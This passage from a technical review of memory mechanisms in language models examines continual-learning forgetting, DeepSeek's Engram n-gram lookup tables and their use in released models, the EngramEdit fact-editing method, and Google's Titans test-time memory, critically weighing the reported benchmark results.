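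A fair test would also use the same training procedure for every method. Lin and colleagues used plain gradient descent for the memory and AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, for the other two methods. They report that the memory still forgot less when all three used AdamW, but that plain gradient descent reduced its forgetting further. The 11% figure is therefore partly due to the optimizer. With plain gradient descent, the other methods learned less and in most cases still forgot a good deal. Step size also affects forgetting. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) presents a schedule that takes smaller steps on text the model predicts badly, which reduced forgetting with no change to the architecture and no loss of accuracy on the new task.

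The most important missing baseline is probably replay, which mixes some of the original training data into the new. Chu, Pai and Ma (2026), in *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning*, trained models on new domains such as mathematics and German. A dense model forgot 21% more than a mixture of experts that had learned about as much. Drawing a quarter of the training text from the original data cut forgetting by about 70% in both models, and reduced their gains on the new domains by only about 6%. Replay therefore affected forgetting far more than the architecture did. Lin and colleagues left replay out because they consider it inefficient: a model that keeps learning has to rehearse more and more old material. That objection is reasonable for an endless stream of updates, but replay would have taken little compute to test on 1,000 facts.

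A lower score after training doesn't always mean that the model has lost the knowledge. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) reports experiments with synthetic biographies in which recall of some old facts collapsed during fine-tuning and then recovered as training continued, although the model never saw those facts again. Some of the 89% loss under full fine-tuning may also be recoverable. Researchers could check by training the fine-tuned model briefly on unrelated text and testing it again.

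## Engram: a lookup table for short word sequences

A memory layer can find the right slot only after earlier layers have turned the text into a useful query. In January 2026, Cheng and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University introduced Engram, a lookup table that instead computes its addresses directly from the last two or three tokens. A phrase such as "Princess of Wales" therefore leads to the same entries in every text. The team tested Engram against mixtures of experts of the same size.

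### From three tokens to one vector

N-gram models go back to Claude Shannon's work in 1948, and researchers later gave n-grams learned vectors. FastText (2017) did this for runs of letters inside words, N-Grammer (2022) added n-gram vectors to a transformer, and OverEncoding (2025) averaged them with the ordinary token embeddings at the input. According to Cheng and colleagues, OverEncoding brought no meaningful improvement to mixtures of experts, even when it made them larger. Engram reads its table inside the network rather than at the input.

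Suppose a text contains "Princess of Wales" and each word is one token. Engram first merges tokens that differ only in capital letters, accents or a leading space, so that "Princess" and "princess" share entries. This shrinks DeepSeek's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens by 23%. For example, 54 tokens become a plain "a".

When the model reaches "Wales", Engram takes the last two tokens, "of wales", and the last three, "princess of wales". Even after merging, there are nearly 10 billion possible pairs and far more triples, too many for each to have its own row. Engram therefore uses hash functions, fixed arithmetic rules that turn any sequence into a row number. Different sequences sometimes get the same number, so Engram has eight hash functions for pairs and eight for triples, each with its own table. "Princess of Wales" may share a row with an unrelated phrase in one table, but is very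 unlikely to share a row with that phrase in all eight. Engram fetches the 16 rows and joins them end to end into one vector, e.

Two learned matrices turn e into a key, W_K e, and a value, W_V e. The value is what the network may add to its own vector at "Wales", and the key determines how much of it gets through:

gate = σ(RMSNorm(h) · RMSNorm(W_K e) / √d)

output = gate × W_V e

Here h is the network's current vector at "Wales" and d is its length. RMSNorm rescales a vector to a standard size, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If we leave out some learned scale factors, the gate equals σ(√d × cos θ), where θ is the angle between the two vectors. With d = 2,560, as in the main experiments, the gate is 0.93 at a cosine of 0.05 and 0.07 at a cosine of −0.05, so a small change in how well the retrieved entry matches the text can take the gate from nearly closed to nearly open.

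By this point, h contains some information from the rest of the text. If the passage is about the royal family, the gate should open. If it is about a pub called the Princess of Wales, the table returns the same rows, and the gate can scale them down. It can't replace them with information about the pub, because it is a single number that multiplies the whole value. A small filter then mixes in the outputs from 3, 6 and 9 tokens earlier, and the network adds the result to its vector before applying attention.

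Cheng and colleagues plotted the gates of a 27-billion-parameter model and found that they open at the end of set phrases such as "Princess of Wales", "Alexander the Great" and "By the way". The model computes eight gates for every token, and the plot shows those that matched phrases best, so the gates as a whole follow phrases less closely than it suggests. *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the values of one gate in a later DeepSeek model on the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?" The gate was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers", so the model drew much more from the table for the rare title than for the common word.

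*A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory* (Lin, 2026) found that the gate in a small model, trained on only 82 million tokens, instead favoured frequent sequences. It did so even after the model had become worse at predicting at those sequences than elsewhere. Perhaps a gate needs far more training than that to become selective. Lin also gave the 100,000 most frequent pairs and the 100,000 most frequent triples rows that they did not share with other sequences. The loss was 4.480 with this change and 4.481 without it, a difference well within the variation between runs.

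### Dividing parameters between experts and table

A fair test of a lookup table has to take the table's parameters from those that a mixture of experts doesn't use for a given token, so Cheng and colleagues defined

inactive parameters = all parameters − parameters used for each token

and divided the inactive ones between experts and table rows in different proportions. Within each comparison, the total size, the computation per token and the training stayed the same. They ran the experiment with models of 5.7 and 9.9 billion parameters, each of which used about a tenth of its parameters per token.

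Both times, the loss followed a U-shaped curve and was lowest when the table had 20% to 25% of the inactive parameters. In the larger model, the loss fell from 1.7248 with no table to 1.7109 with about 20% in the table (a fall in perplexity from 5.61 to 5.53). With 60% in the table, the model did about as well as with no table, although it had only 43 experts instead of 99.

The researchers take the curve as evidence that experts and lookup do different jobs. A simpler explanation is that adding experts and adding rows both bring diminishing returns. A mixture of two such resources will usually work better than either alone, whether or not language divides into reasoning and stock phrases.

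The best share also depends on what one measures. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), by the Qwen team, reports that at a fixed size, the division with the lowest loss did not have the best test scores. Enlarging the n-gram vocabulary kept lowering the loss after the scores had levelled off. Other developers have chosen much larger tables. N-gram vectors make up 46% of the parameters in LongCat-Flash-Lite, the model described in *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026).

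When a model's total size isn't fixed, enlarging the table keeps improving the model. Cheng and colleagues attached tables of 258,000 to 10 million slots to the same 3-billion-parameter model, and the loss fell steadily as the table grew, with no extra computation per token.

### Two models with 27 billion parameters

For the main comparison, the team trained a mixture of experts with 26.7 billion parameters on 262 billion tokens. They then trained a second model, Engram-27B, on the same data in the same order. It had 55 selectable experts per layer instead of 72, and the team used the 5.7 billion parameters this freed for tables in layers 2 and 15. Both models used 3.8 billion parameters per token. A third model, Engram-40B, had the same experts as Engram-27B, but its tables had 18.5 billion parameters.

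| Test | Subject | Mixture of experts | Engram-27B | Engram-40B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Facts about little-known subjects | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| TriviaQA | General trivia | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many fields | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| CCPM | Matching lines of classical Chinese poetry | 79.6 | 87.1 | 87.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 70.1 | 73.8 | 76.4 |
| BBH | Difficult reasoning tasks | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
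| MATH | Competition mathematics | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| HumanEval | Short programs | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

Engram-27B beat the mixture of experts on all 27 benchmarks. The team trained only one model of each kind, so some of the smaller differences could be chance, but chance is unlikely to produce such a consistent result. The two models had equal parameters and used equal computation, so the result supports the argument for a lookup table.

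The gains are oddly distributed for a memory, though. Scores on PopQA and TriviaQA, the two tests that most directly measure recall, rose by 0.2 and 1.9 points, while the BBH score rose by 5.0. The largest gain, 7.5 points, was on classical poems, which consist of fixed phrases and so suit an n-gram table well.

The small factual gains agree with the earlier measurements, in which a model's capacity for facts depended mainly on its total number of parameters. Moving 5.7 billion parameters from experts to a table leaves the total unchanged, so it shouldn't make much room for new facts. Engram-40B had nearly 50% more parameters, but it gained only another 1.1 points on TriviaQA and 1.8 on PopQA. Cheng and colleagues think it was undertrained, since its lead in training loss was still growing when training ended. A row changes only when one of its sequences appears in the training text, and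 most names rarely do.

### Comparisons by other groups

Two other groups trained mixtures of experts with and without Engram, in each case as a baseline for a design of their own. The averages are over nine tests in the first group's experiments and five in the second's:

| Group | Total parameters | Training tokens | Mixture of experts | With Engram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory Grafting* | 0.92 billion | 50 billion | 45.6 | 45.0 |
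| *Memory Grafting* | 2.8 billion | 100 billion | 52.0 | 52.4 |
| *Lngram* | 2 billion | 35 billion | 51.5 | 52.3 |

*Memory Grafting* (Cheng, Guan et al., 2026) suggests that the smallest model did worse with Engram because the Engram table was too small, which made more sequences share rows. But nearly all of the drop came from one test of yes-or-no questions, where the score fell by 9 points. On the other eight tests, the model with Engram was ahead by an average of about half a point. *Lngram* (Zheng, Xia et al., 2026) notes that its Engram model used about 40 million more parameters per token than the model without Engram, which gave the Engram model a slight advantage.

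These gains look much smaller than DeepSeek's, but the tests also differed. All three papers used three common-sense tests (HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande), and on those even Engram-27B gained only 0.9 points on average. Neither group ran BBH or a test of factual recall such as TriviaQA. Their results confirm that an n-gram table can help a little at equal size, but don't test the large reasoning gains DeepSeek reported.

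The advantage could also shrink with more training, as an ordinary model learns the same phrases. Zheng and colleagues have some evidence of this from Lngram, their variant of Engram, which computes its addresses from the network's internal vectors instead of from tokens. Its average lead over a plain mixture of experts was 1.5 points after 35 billion training tokens and 0.5 after 140 billion, on the four tests they used both times. DeepSeek's comparison used 262 billion tokens, less than 1% of what the company used to train DeepSeek-V4. On the other hand, DeepSeek and Qwen both later released models that include n-gram tables and were trained for much longer.

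### Has the table freed up layers?

Cheng and colleagues attribute the reasoning gains to the layers Engram frees for other work. They borrow an example from Ghandeharioun and colleagues, who traced in 2024 how a model works out who "Diana, Princess of Wales" is. The vector at "Wales" represented a country in the first three layers, a royal title in the fourth and fifth, and Diana in the sixth. A table that supplied the title immediately would free several of those layers. Attention would still have to connect Diana with the title, because her name lies outside the three tokens Engram looks up.

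The researchers looked for this effect in two ways. First, they applied the model's final output step to the vectors in each layer, as if the network ended there, and compared the resulting prediction with the real one. The early layers' predictions were closer to the final one in the Engram models. Second, they measured which names in a large set had similar vectors in each layer of the two 27-billion-parameter models, and matched each layer to the layer of the other model with the most similar pattern. Layer 5 of Engram-27B matched roughly layer 12 of the mixture of experts.

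A shift of seven layers out of 30 would be a large saving. But the researchers measured it at the last token of names, where a lookup table should help most, and the shift may be smaller in ordinary text. Zheng and colleagues found a shift of only two to three layers with Lngram. When they cut their model from 24 layers to 23, its average score was still slightly higher than that of the full mixture of experts, but it did worse on two of the five tests. Supporting the claim of seven layers would require removing several layers from an Engram model and showing that it still performs as well.

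The best position for the table also supports the explanation. Cheng and colleagues added a table of 1.6 billion parameters to a 12-layer model and moved it from layer to layer. It worked best in layer 2, where the loss was 1.770, compared with 1.808 without a table. It became less useful in higher layers. If the table only added storage, its position should matter less. It did worse in layer 1 than in layer 2, probably because the gate needs at least one round of attention before it can use the context. Product-key memories, by contrast, worked best in the later middle layers.

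Splitting the table between layers 2 and 6 lowered the loss slightly further, to 1.768. Removing the gate, token merging, or the separate gates for the network's parallel vectors did the most harm, while removing the small filter made little difference.

### Longer texts

The team makes a similar argument about attention. If a table handles phrases, attention has less to do with neighbouring words and can look further back. To test this, they trained the models further on long texts and had them search passages of up to 32,000 tokens. A better model tends to do better at this whatever its design, so they also used an earlier version of Engram-27B, saved when its loss was the same as that of the finished mixture of experts:

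| Task | Mixture of experts | Engram-27B, equal loss | Engram-27B, equal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding one hidden item | 100.0 | 97.6 | 99.3 |
| Finding several hidden items at once | 84.2 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| Following a chain of variables | 77.0 | 87.2 | 89.0 |
| Listing the most frequent words | 73.0 | 98.6 | 99.3 |
| Answering questions about documents | 34.5 | 37.5 | 40.5 |

These are large improvements on tasks where the answer is in the context window, and they are hard to attribute to a generally better model because the models compared had equal loss. It is less certain that they come from freed attention, since the scores don't measure what the attention heads were doing. The tasks depend on recognising the same label or word in two places, and a vector that identifies a short sequence could help with that directly. In Zheng and colleagues' tests on books, Lngram predicted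 text better than the ordinary model at every length up to 64,000 tokens, but its advantage was greatest at short and medium lengths. If freed attention were the main benefit, the advantage might be expected to grow with length.

### Switching the table off

Cheng and colleagues tested what the table contributes by setting its output to zero in the trained Engram-27B. The model kept 29% to 44% of its score on factual benchmarks and 81% to 93% on reading comprehension, where the passage contains the answer. They conclude that the table is the "primary repository for parametric knowledge".

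The experiment shows that the model needs the table much more for recall than for reading, but it overstates what the table adds. With the table silenced, Engram-27B's TriviaQA score fell from 50.7 to about 15, or 29% of the original. The mixture-of-experts model, which never had a table, scored 48.8, so experts can evidently learn most of the lost facts just as well. A model trained with a table comes to rely on it, and the researchers warn that silencing the table creates conditions that never occurred in training. They could have compared the damage with the effect of disabling an equal share of the experts in the other model.

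Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?*, show that such a test can mislead. They put Engram into a model that generates an image one small piece at a time. When they switched it off after training, FID, an error score for generated images, rose from 4.9 to 115. But when they trained another model from scratch with a table of fixed random numbers, its FID was only 0.10 worse than with a learned table. The image model had come to depend on the extra pathway but hardly needed the table's contents.

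Language models may well be different. In that study, Engram never produced better images than an ordinary model of the same size, so there was little benefit to explain. In language models, the table's contents do seem to matter. *Memory Grafting* filled most of a table with fixed vectors from a larger trained model. The average score of its smallest model ranged from 45.8 to 47.0 depending on which large model supplied the vectors, although the design was otherwise the same. Training a language model with a random table would still be the clearest test.

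Chen and colleagues repeated the silencing test on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a released model with Engram tables. With the tables silenced, the model kept 30% of its score on PopQA but 83% on TriviaQA, where Engram-27B had kept 29%. A larger model with much more training may also store common facts outside the table and depend on the table mainly for rare ones.

They also rounded the numbers in the rows to about one bit each, which is a gentler change than removing the rows and better evidence that the rows contain facts. Accuracy on PopQA fell by 6.2 points for the least-known quarter of subjects but by only 1.5 for the best-known quarter, and TriviaQA hardly changed. When asked who wrote *The Pianoplayers*, the model answered Ellen Gilchrist instead of Anthony Burgess. Using the rounded rows only to compute the gates did no harm, so the errors came from the rounded values.

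### Keeping the table off the GPU

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), whose fast memory is expensive and limited. A mixture of experts uses the vectors it has just computed to choose its experts, so a system can't determine far in advance which ones it will need. Engram's row numbers depend only on the tokens, so a program can compute them as soon as it has the text, fetch the rows from the computer's ordinary memory, and deliver them while the GPU is still computing the first layer.

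Cheng and colleagues tested this with a table of 100 billion parameters in the second layer of two smaller models:

| Main model | Tokens per second without the table | With the table in ordinary memory | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 9,032 | 8,858 | 1.9% |
| 8 billion parameters | 6,316 | 6,140 | 2.8% |

The test measured only speed, so it doesn't show that a table of this size would make the models better. It was a fairly hard case, because every row had to come from ordinary memory. A few phrases account for most lookups, so a system could keep those on the GPU and the rare ones on disk.

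The table still has to be stored. Chen and colleagues report that the tables of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash take up 203 gigabytes, or 40% of the model's files. On a machine with eight GPUs, the key-value cache could be only a ninth as large when the tables were in GPU memory as when they were in ordinary memory. During training, the tables have to be spread across the GPUs because their rows are still changing.

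### A fixed table

Engram's rows stay fixed after training, like the rest of the weights, so the table can't store new facts. It lets the model retrieve what it has already learned with less computation. Because the model learns the rows by predicting the next token, it may also have the same trouble with reversed questions as an ordinary transformer.

Developers know the table's addresses in advance, so they can tell which rows a name uses and change what the model reads there. Cai and colleagues leave the trained table unchanged and add a separate correction for each n-gram they want to edit.

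## Engram after training: released models and edited facts

Within a year of the Engram paper, DeepSeek and the Qwen team both released models with n-gram tables. These releases show whether the design works at full scale. Tests of EngramEdit, an editing method from Cai and colleagues, show how well developers can change facts in such a table after training.

### Three released models

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came out in September 2026, a few weeks after the Qwen team's report on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) gives the exact dimensions of the Qwen table. Kellogg's *Qwen4's 35B is really about 55B* (2026) describes the table in a smaller model, Qwen4-35B.

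| | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Qwen4-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters outside the table | 552 billion | 125 billion | 35 billion |
| Parameters in the table | 196 billion | 51 billion | 20.5 billion |
| Layers that read it | 2 and 15 | 2 | 2 |
| Length of sequences | 2, 3 and 4 tokens | 2 and 3 tokens | 2 and 3 tokens |
| Rows read per token | 48 | 16 | 16 |
| Numbers per row | 256 | 160 | 128 |

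DeepSeek made few changes to its original design. It added four-token sequences and dropped the small filter after the gate because the filter's benefit didn't justify the extra complexity. It also replaced the usual optimizer, Adam, which would have needed too much memory for a table this large. The new optimizer rescales each update so that the rows it changes move by similar amounts. This may help the rows for rare phrases, which are updated less often.

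*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* compares the model with its predecessors, which differ from it in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the table's effect. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* reports more informative experiments, in which the Qwen team removed experts to make room for a table, as DeepSeek had done in January. With a quarter of the parameters in the table, the loss fell slightly, from 1.202 to 1.197, but the average score on nine benchmarks was 58.2, against 58.5 with experts alone. On BBH, the reasoning test where Engram-27B had gained five points, the scores were 65.5 with the table and 65.7 without it.

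This is a serious failure to reproduce DeepSeek's result. One possible reason is that the Qwen team trained for longer, on 300 tokens per active parameter against about 70 in DeepSeek's comparison. The lead of Lngram, a related design, also shrank with longer training.

A table did help when the Qwen team added it without removing any experts. A moderate-sized table raised the BBH score from 53.4 to 57.6 and the MATH score from 32.5 to 37.3. Larger tables brought no further gains on these two tests, but scores on Chinese exams kept rising. On C-Eval, the score rose from 66.9 without a table to 74.9 with the largest one.

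The table's position hardly affected the loss, which was between 1.541 and 1.544 wherever the team put the table, from the first layer to the 25th, compared with 1.585 without one. This weakens the argument that a table helps by freeing the early layers, since a table at layer 25 comes too late to do that. The team chose layer 2 to leave time for fetching the rows.

Training can also leave a table almost unused. *Think Twice* (2026), the report on the two Metis-1.6 models, describes gates that ended up with average values between 0.0001 and 0.0031. The larger model did very slightly better with its table removed, and the developers released both models without one. They partly blame collisions, because each hash function had only about 1.7 million rows to cover 805 billion tokens of training text. By comparison, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has about 16 million rows per hash function. The Metis developers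 plan a table of 50 billion parameters for their next model.

### Fewer facts than V4-Pro

DeepSeek (2026) announced V4.1-Flash with benchmark results ahead of its larger model V4-Pro, which it is phasing out. The company's tests of the base models, before any training as assistants, show that this doesn't extend to recalling facts:

| | V4-Flash | V4.1-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters, including any table | 284 billion | 748 billion | 1,600 billion |
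| SimpleQA-Verified (short factual questions) | 30.1 | 42.3 | 55.2 |
| MultiLoKo (local knowledge in many languages) | 42.6 | 45.5 | 50.9 |
| SuperGPQA (specialist exam questions) | 46.5 | 53.1 | 53.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (general exam questions) | 68.3 | 74.1 | 73.5 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 69.5 | 79.4 | 76.8 |

The technical report describes V4.1-Flash's world knowledge as comparable to V4-Pro's. That is fair for the exams, which also reward reasoning, but V4.1-Flash scores 13 points lower than V4-Pro on SimpleQA-Verified.

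Factual scores tend to rise with the logarithm of a model's size, so a straight line between the two older models' scores can roughly predict those of other sizes. On SimpleQA-Verified, it predicts about 40 for a model with 552 billion parameters and about 44 for one with 748 billion. V4.1-Flash scored 42.3, which is consistent with its table holding some extra facts, but fewer than the same number of ordinary parameters would. On MultiLoKo, the predictions are 45.8 and 47.2, and V4.1-Flash scored 45.5, which shows no benefit from the table. The line is based on only two models, and V4.1-Flash also had different training data, so these figures can't settle how much the table stores. They do suggest that the table doesn't make up for the missing 850 billion parameters.

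The efficiency argument for tables is much stronger. DeepSeek trained its table on 45 trillion tokens without instability, and the model reads only about one in 16 million of the table's numbers for each token. Qwen4-35B's table takes up about 41 gigabytes, but the model needs only 4 kilobytes of it per token. Since the rest can stay outside the GPU, a table can be worth having even if each of its parameters contributes less than a parameter in an expert. Efficiency alone would give developers good reason to adopt tables, whether or not transformers lack a proper memory.

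### One fact, many addresses

Suppose Alex moves from Lab M to Lab N. Given the prompt "The employer of Alex is", a model with an n-gram table looks up the entries for "of alex" and "employer of alex" when it reaches the name. Given "Which lab employs Alex?", it looks up "employs alex" and "lab employs alex" instead. Changing the first two entries would not affect the answer to the second question. It could also cause errors elsewhere, because "of alex" appears in sentences about Alex's birthplace and about other people called Alex.

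EngramEdit, the method of Cai and colleagues, deals with this in three steps:

1. **Collect wordings.** The model writes several paraphrases of the original prompt, varying above all the words just before the name.
2. **Find a target.** With all the weights fixed, the editor searches for one vector, δ, that makes "Lab N" the likely answer when added to the table's output at the last token of the name. The same δ has to work for all the wordings. As in ROME, penalties keep it small and protect the way the model continues "Alex is a".
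3. **Divide the change among the entries.** The editor calculates corrections to the entries that together add up to roughly δ in each wording.

The third step covers a whole batch of facts at once. Let A be a table of zeros and ones with a row for each wording and a column for each word sequence, containing a 1 where the wording reads the sequence. The rows of B are the target changes, and the rows of U are the unknown corrections u₁, u₂ and so on. The editor minimises

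‖AU − B‖² + λ₁‖u₁‖² + λ₂‖u₂‖² + …

The first term measures how far the combined corrections miss their targets. The others penalise large corrections, with a higher λ for sequences that are short or common. The exact solution is

U = (AᵀA + Λ)⁻¹ AᵀB

where Λ is a diagonal matrix of the λ's.

Take two edits, to Alex's employer and birthplace, with one wording each: "The employer of Alex is" and "The birthplace of Alex is". To keep the arithmetic simple, let each vector be a single number, and suppose that the first edit needs a change of 11 and the second a change of −4. Both wordings read "of alex", so its entry gets a higher penalty:

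| Sequence | Read by | λ | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| of alex | Both | 1 | 1 |
| employer of alex | The employer prompt | 0.25 | 8 |
| birthplace of alex | The birthplace prompt | 0.25 | −4 |

The employer prompt gets 1 + 8 = 9 of the 11 it needs, and the birthplace prompt gets 1 − 4 = −3 of its −4. The shared entry hardly changes, so most of each correction comes from the entry specific to that prompt. If the editor solved for each fact separately and added up the corrections, the totals would be 8.5 and −1.5, and the birthplace edit would get less than half of its target.

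Cai and colleagues also prove a limit on the side effects. Let pⱼ be the probability that an unrelated text reads sequence j, and s the largest number of edited sequences that the model can read at one position. The average squared change in the table's output on unrelated text is then at most

s × (p₁‖u₁‖² + p₂‖u₂‖² + …)

This is why common sequences get higher penalties. Nobody knows the probabilities exactly, so the editor estimates them from each sequence's length and its frequency in a body of text. The limit applies to the vectors, and even a small change in one could occasionally change an answer.

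### Results on LongCat-Flash-Lite

Cai and colleagues tested the method on only one model, LongCat-Flash-Lite, which averages its n-gram vectors with the ordinary token embeddings and has no gate. They made 2,000 edits from each of two datasets, in successive batches. MoEEdit, the strongest competing method on CounterFact, changes the experts' weights.

| Method | CounterFact: efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | ZsRE: efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
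|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 | 36.9 | 36.5 | 41.6 |
| Fine-tuning experts | 94.9 | 63.6 | 43.8 | 76.7 | 76.8 | 43.1 |
| MoEEdit | 99.1 | 67.1 | 63.5 | 85.1 | 78.7 | 44.4 |
| Fine-tuning table entries | 99.0 | 59.1 | 85.2 | 66.9 | 56.5 | 36.9 |
| EngramEdit | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 | 97.3 | 93.7 | 38.3 |

The most useful comparison is the fourth row, where simply fine-tuning the entries that the model reads at the end of the name in the original prompt gave the same CounterFact specificity as EngramEdit. The protection of unrelated facts therefore seems to come mainly from Engram's table. Generalization was 38 points lower, which shows how much the paraphrases and the joint calculation add. When Cai and colleagues solved for each wording separately, generalization on CounterFact fell from 97.0 to 72.8 and efficacy on ZsRE from 97.3 to 57.4. The CounterFact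 scoring is as lenient as in the ROME experiments.

The remaining failures fit the explanation that a fact has many addresses. For about 2% of the test paraphrases, the model read none of the entries that EngramEdit had changed for the fact, and these paraphrases accounted for half of the generalization failures. In over 92% of the new errors on unrelated questions, the model had read a changed entry.

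On ZsRE, EngramEdit lowered specificity from 41.6 to 38.3, while MoEEdit and fine-tuning the experts both raised it. This score counts correct answers to unrelated questions, so an editor can raise it by turning wrong answers into right ones, which accounts for part of the other methods' gains. EngramEdit kept most of the answers that were right before editing, but overall accuracy on the unrelated questions still fell by about 8% relative to the unedited model.

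Cai and colleagues also switched off the corrections for one fact at a time. On average, the model went back to preferring the old answer, whereas switching off an equal number of unrelated corrections had no effect. This is better evidence than switching off a whole table, because it ties a particular fact to particular entries. A developer could also undo an edit this way. Kellogg suggests treating such changes as versioned patches, which a company could test before release and withdraw if they caused problems.

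The multi-hop results depend on whether the model writes out its reasoning. In one of the 3,000 test cases from MQuAKE, the edits make the football coach Fernando Santos a British citizen and Emmerson Mnangagwa the British head of state, and the question is who heads the country of which Santos is a citizen. EngramEdit had a threefold lead over the best other method when the model wrote out its reasoning, but did only about as well as ordinary fine-tuning when the model had to answer immediately. This is probably because the model can't read the edited entries for the United Kingdom until it has written that name, which doesn't appear in the question.

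For a similar reason, edits probably work in one direction only, as they do with ROME.

After 5,000 CounterFact edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tests, though it got noticeably worse at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. EngramEdit remained ahead of the other editors. The comparison didn't include AlphaEdit, which edits ordinary feed-forward layers, or the recalculation method that kept Qwen3-8B working through 10,000 edits, so it doesn't show that a model needs a table to keep working after many edits.

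It is also unclear how well the method would work on the DeepSeek and Qwen models. In those models, changing a row alters the gate as well as the value, so the corrections no longer simply add up. Cai and colleagues derived a version for gated tables but didn't test it.

### Training the table on new material

Developers can also train a table's rows on new text. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* describes training Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on seven tasks in turn, changing only the rows the model looked up for each task's training texts. Each task used between 51,000 and 150,000 rows, and all seven together changed 0.21% of the table. A task shared at most 4,911 rows with earlier tasks, so there was little direct overwriting.

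According to Kellogg, these updates preserved more of the model's existing ability in mathematics and coding than LoRA did, but the model learned less of the new material. Gupta and colleagues found the same trade-off when they added memory layers to a small Qwen model. Updating only a few rows protects what the model already knows, but may limit how much it can learn.

### Reading another model's table

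The address of an entry depends only on the text, so two models could in principle share a table. But the models may split text into different tokens, and the vectors in a table suit the network trained with it. *Tokenizer-Agnostic Engram Module* (2026) describes an attempt to solve both problems. The researchers trained one model with a table of 2 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens and froze the table. They then trained a second model of about 0.7 billion parameters from scratch and connected it to the frozen table through a new module.

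The second model learned to use the table, and switching the table off made a substantial difference. This result depended on N, the module's setting for the length of the n-grams, which was 7 in this model. In a third model with N set to 1, switching the table off made hardly any difference.

Switching off a model's table can't establish that the model reads anything useful from it, as the image generator with a random table showed. Training another copy of the second model with a frozen random table would show how much the second model gains from what the first model learned.

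Even if the gain is real, the second model had to learn to read the table during its own training, so this isn't a way to add knowledge to a finished model. EngramEdit also calculates its target vectors for one particular network, so the same change to an entry could have a different effect in another.

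## Titans, Hope and sleep: memory written after training

A developer has to run a training or editing program to change what a memory layer or an n-gram table stores. Other designs let new text directly change some of the network's weights while the model is in use. They address the critics' claim that a transformer has no path from its context to its weights. Google researchers developed three such designs, each building on the last: Titans, Hope and a procedure they call sleep.

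### Titans: a memory that changes with every token

*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) adds a small feed-forward network, M, to a transformer and keeps training M as the model processes text. Two matrices turn each token's vector into a key k and a value v, as in attention. Attention would save both in the key-value cache, but Titans adjusts the weights of M so that the input k gives an output closer to v. Unlike the cache, M stays the same size however long the text is.

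The error that the adjustment reduces is

loss = ‖M(k) − v‖²

and the update for token t is

Sₜ = ηₜ Sₜ₋₁ − θₜ ∇loss

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ) Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

The gradient, ∇loss, is large when M predicts the value badly, so Titans calls it surprise. An unexpected token changes the memory more than a predictable one, and θ scales the change.

The term ηₜSₜ₋₁ is momentum, which carries over part of the previous change. The gradient can become very small after a few surprising tokens, and without momentum the memory would then miss what comes next, even if it belongs to the same event. The factor 1 − α shrinks all the old weights to make room for new information. The network computes α, η and θ from the current token. At a change of subject, for example, it can cut off the momentum by setting η near 0, or clear the whole memory by setting α near 1.

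Here is one step with a memory that consists of a single number m, so that M(k) = m × k. Suppose m is 0.5, the key is 2, the value is 3 and the previous change was 0.2. Let θ = 0.05, η = 0.5 and α = 0.1:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.5 × 2 | 1 |
| Gradient | 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 | −8 |
| Change from surprise | −0.05 × (−8) | 0.4 |
| Change from momentum | 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.1 |
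| Old memory after forgetting | (1 − 0.1) × 0.5 | 0.45 |
| New memory | 0.45 + 0.4 + 0.1 | 0.95 |

The prediction for this key rises from 1 to 1.9, closer to the target of 3. If the same pair came up again straight away, the change from surprise would be only 0.22.

The network reads the memory by computing a query q and evaluating M(q), which doesn't change M's weights. Ordinary training before release sets the model's other weights, including the matrices that produce the keys and values. This training therefore teaches the model what to write into M, and the model does the writing while it is in use.

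The version of Titans that did best on long texts splits the text into segments. For each segment, it reads M, puts the resulting vectors in front of the segment's vectors, and applies attention to all of them together. It then uses the output of attention to update M. Memories and current text still share the same softmax, so this design doesn't fix interference between them.

### Long texts and small models

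The Titans models had between 170 million and 760 million parameters. These are the results at the largest size, after training on 30 billion tokens:

| Model | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average on eight tests |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 25.2 | 48.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet-H2, an older mix of attention and fixed-size memory | 19.9 | 51.4 |
| Titans memory without attention | 20.0 | 51.5 |
| Titans, memory placed in the context | 19.9 | 52.5 |
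| Titans, memory added through a gate | 18.6 | 52.5 |

Titans clearly beat the transformer, but its advantage over the older mixed design was only about one point on the tests.

The memory made a bigger difference in searches for one item hidden in a long text. In the hardest version, with 16,000 tokens, three earlier designs with fixed-size memories (TTT, Mamba2 and DeltaNet) all scored 0%. The Titans memory scored 80.6% without attention and 95.2% with it, although training had used texts of only 4,000 tokens. Without attention, the model could hardly have found the item except through M, so the updates must have stored it there.

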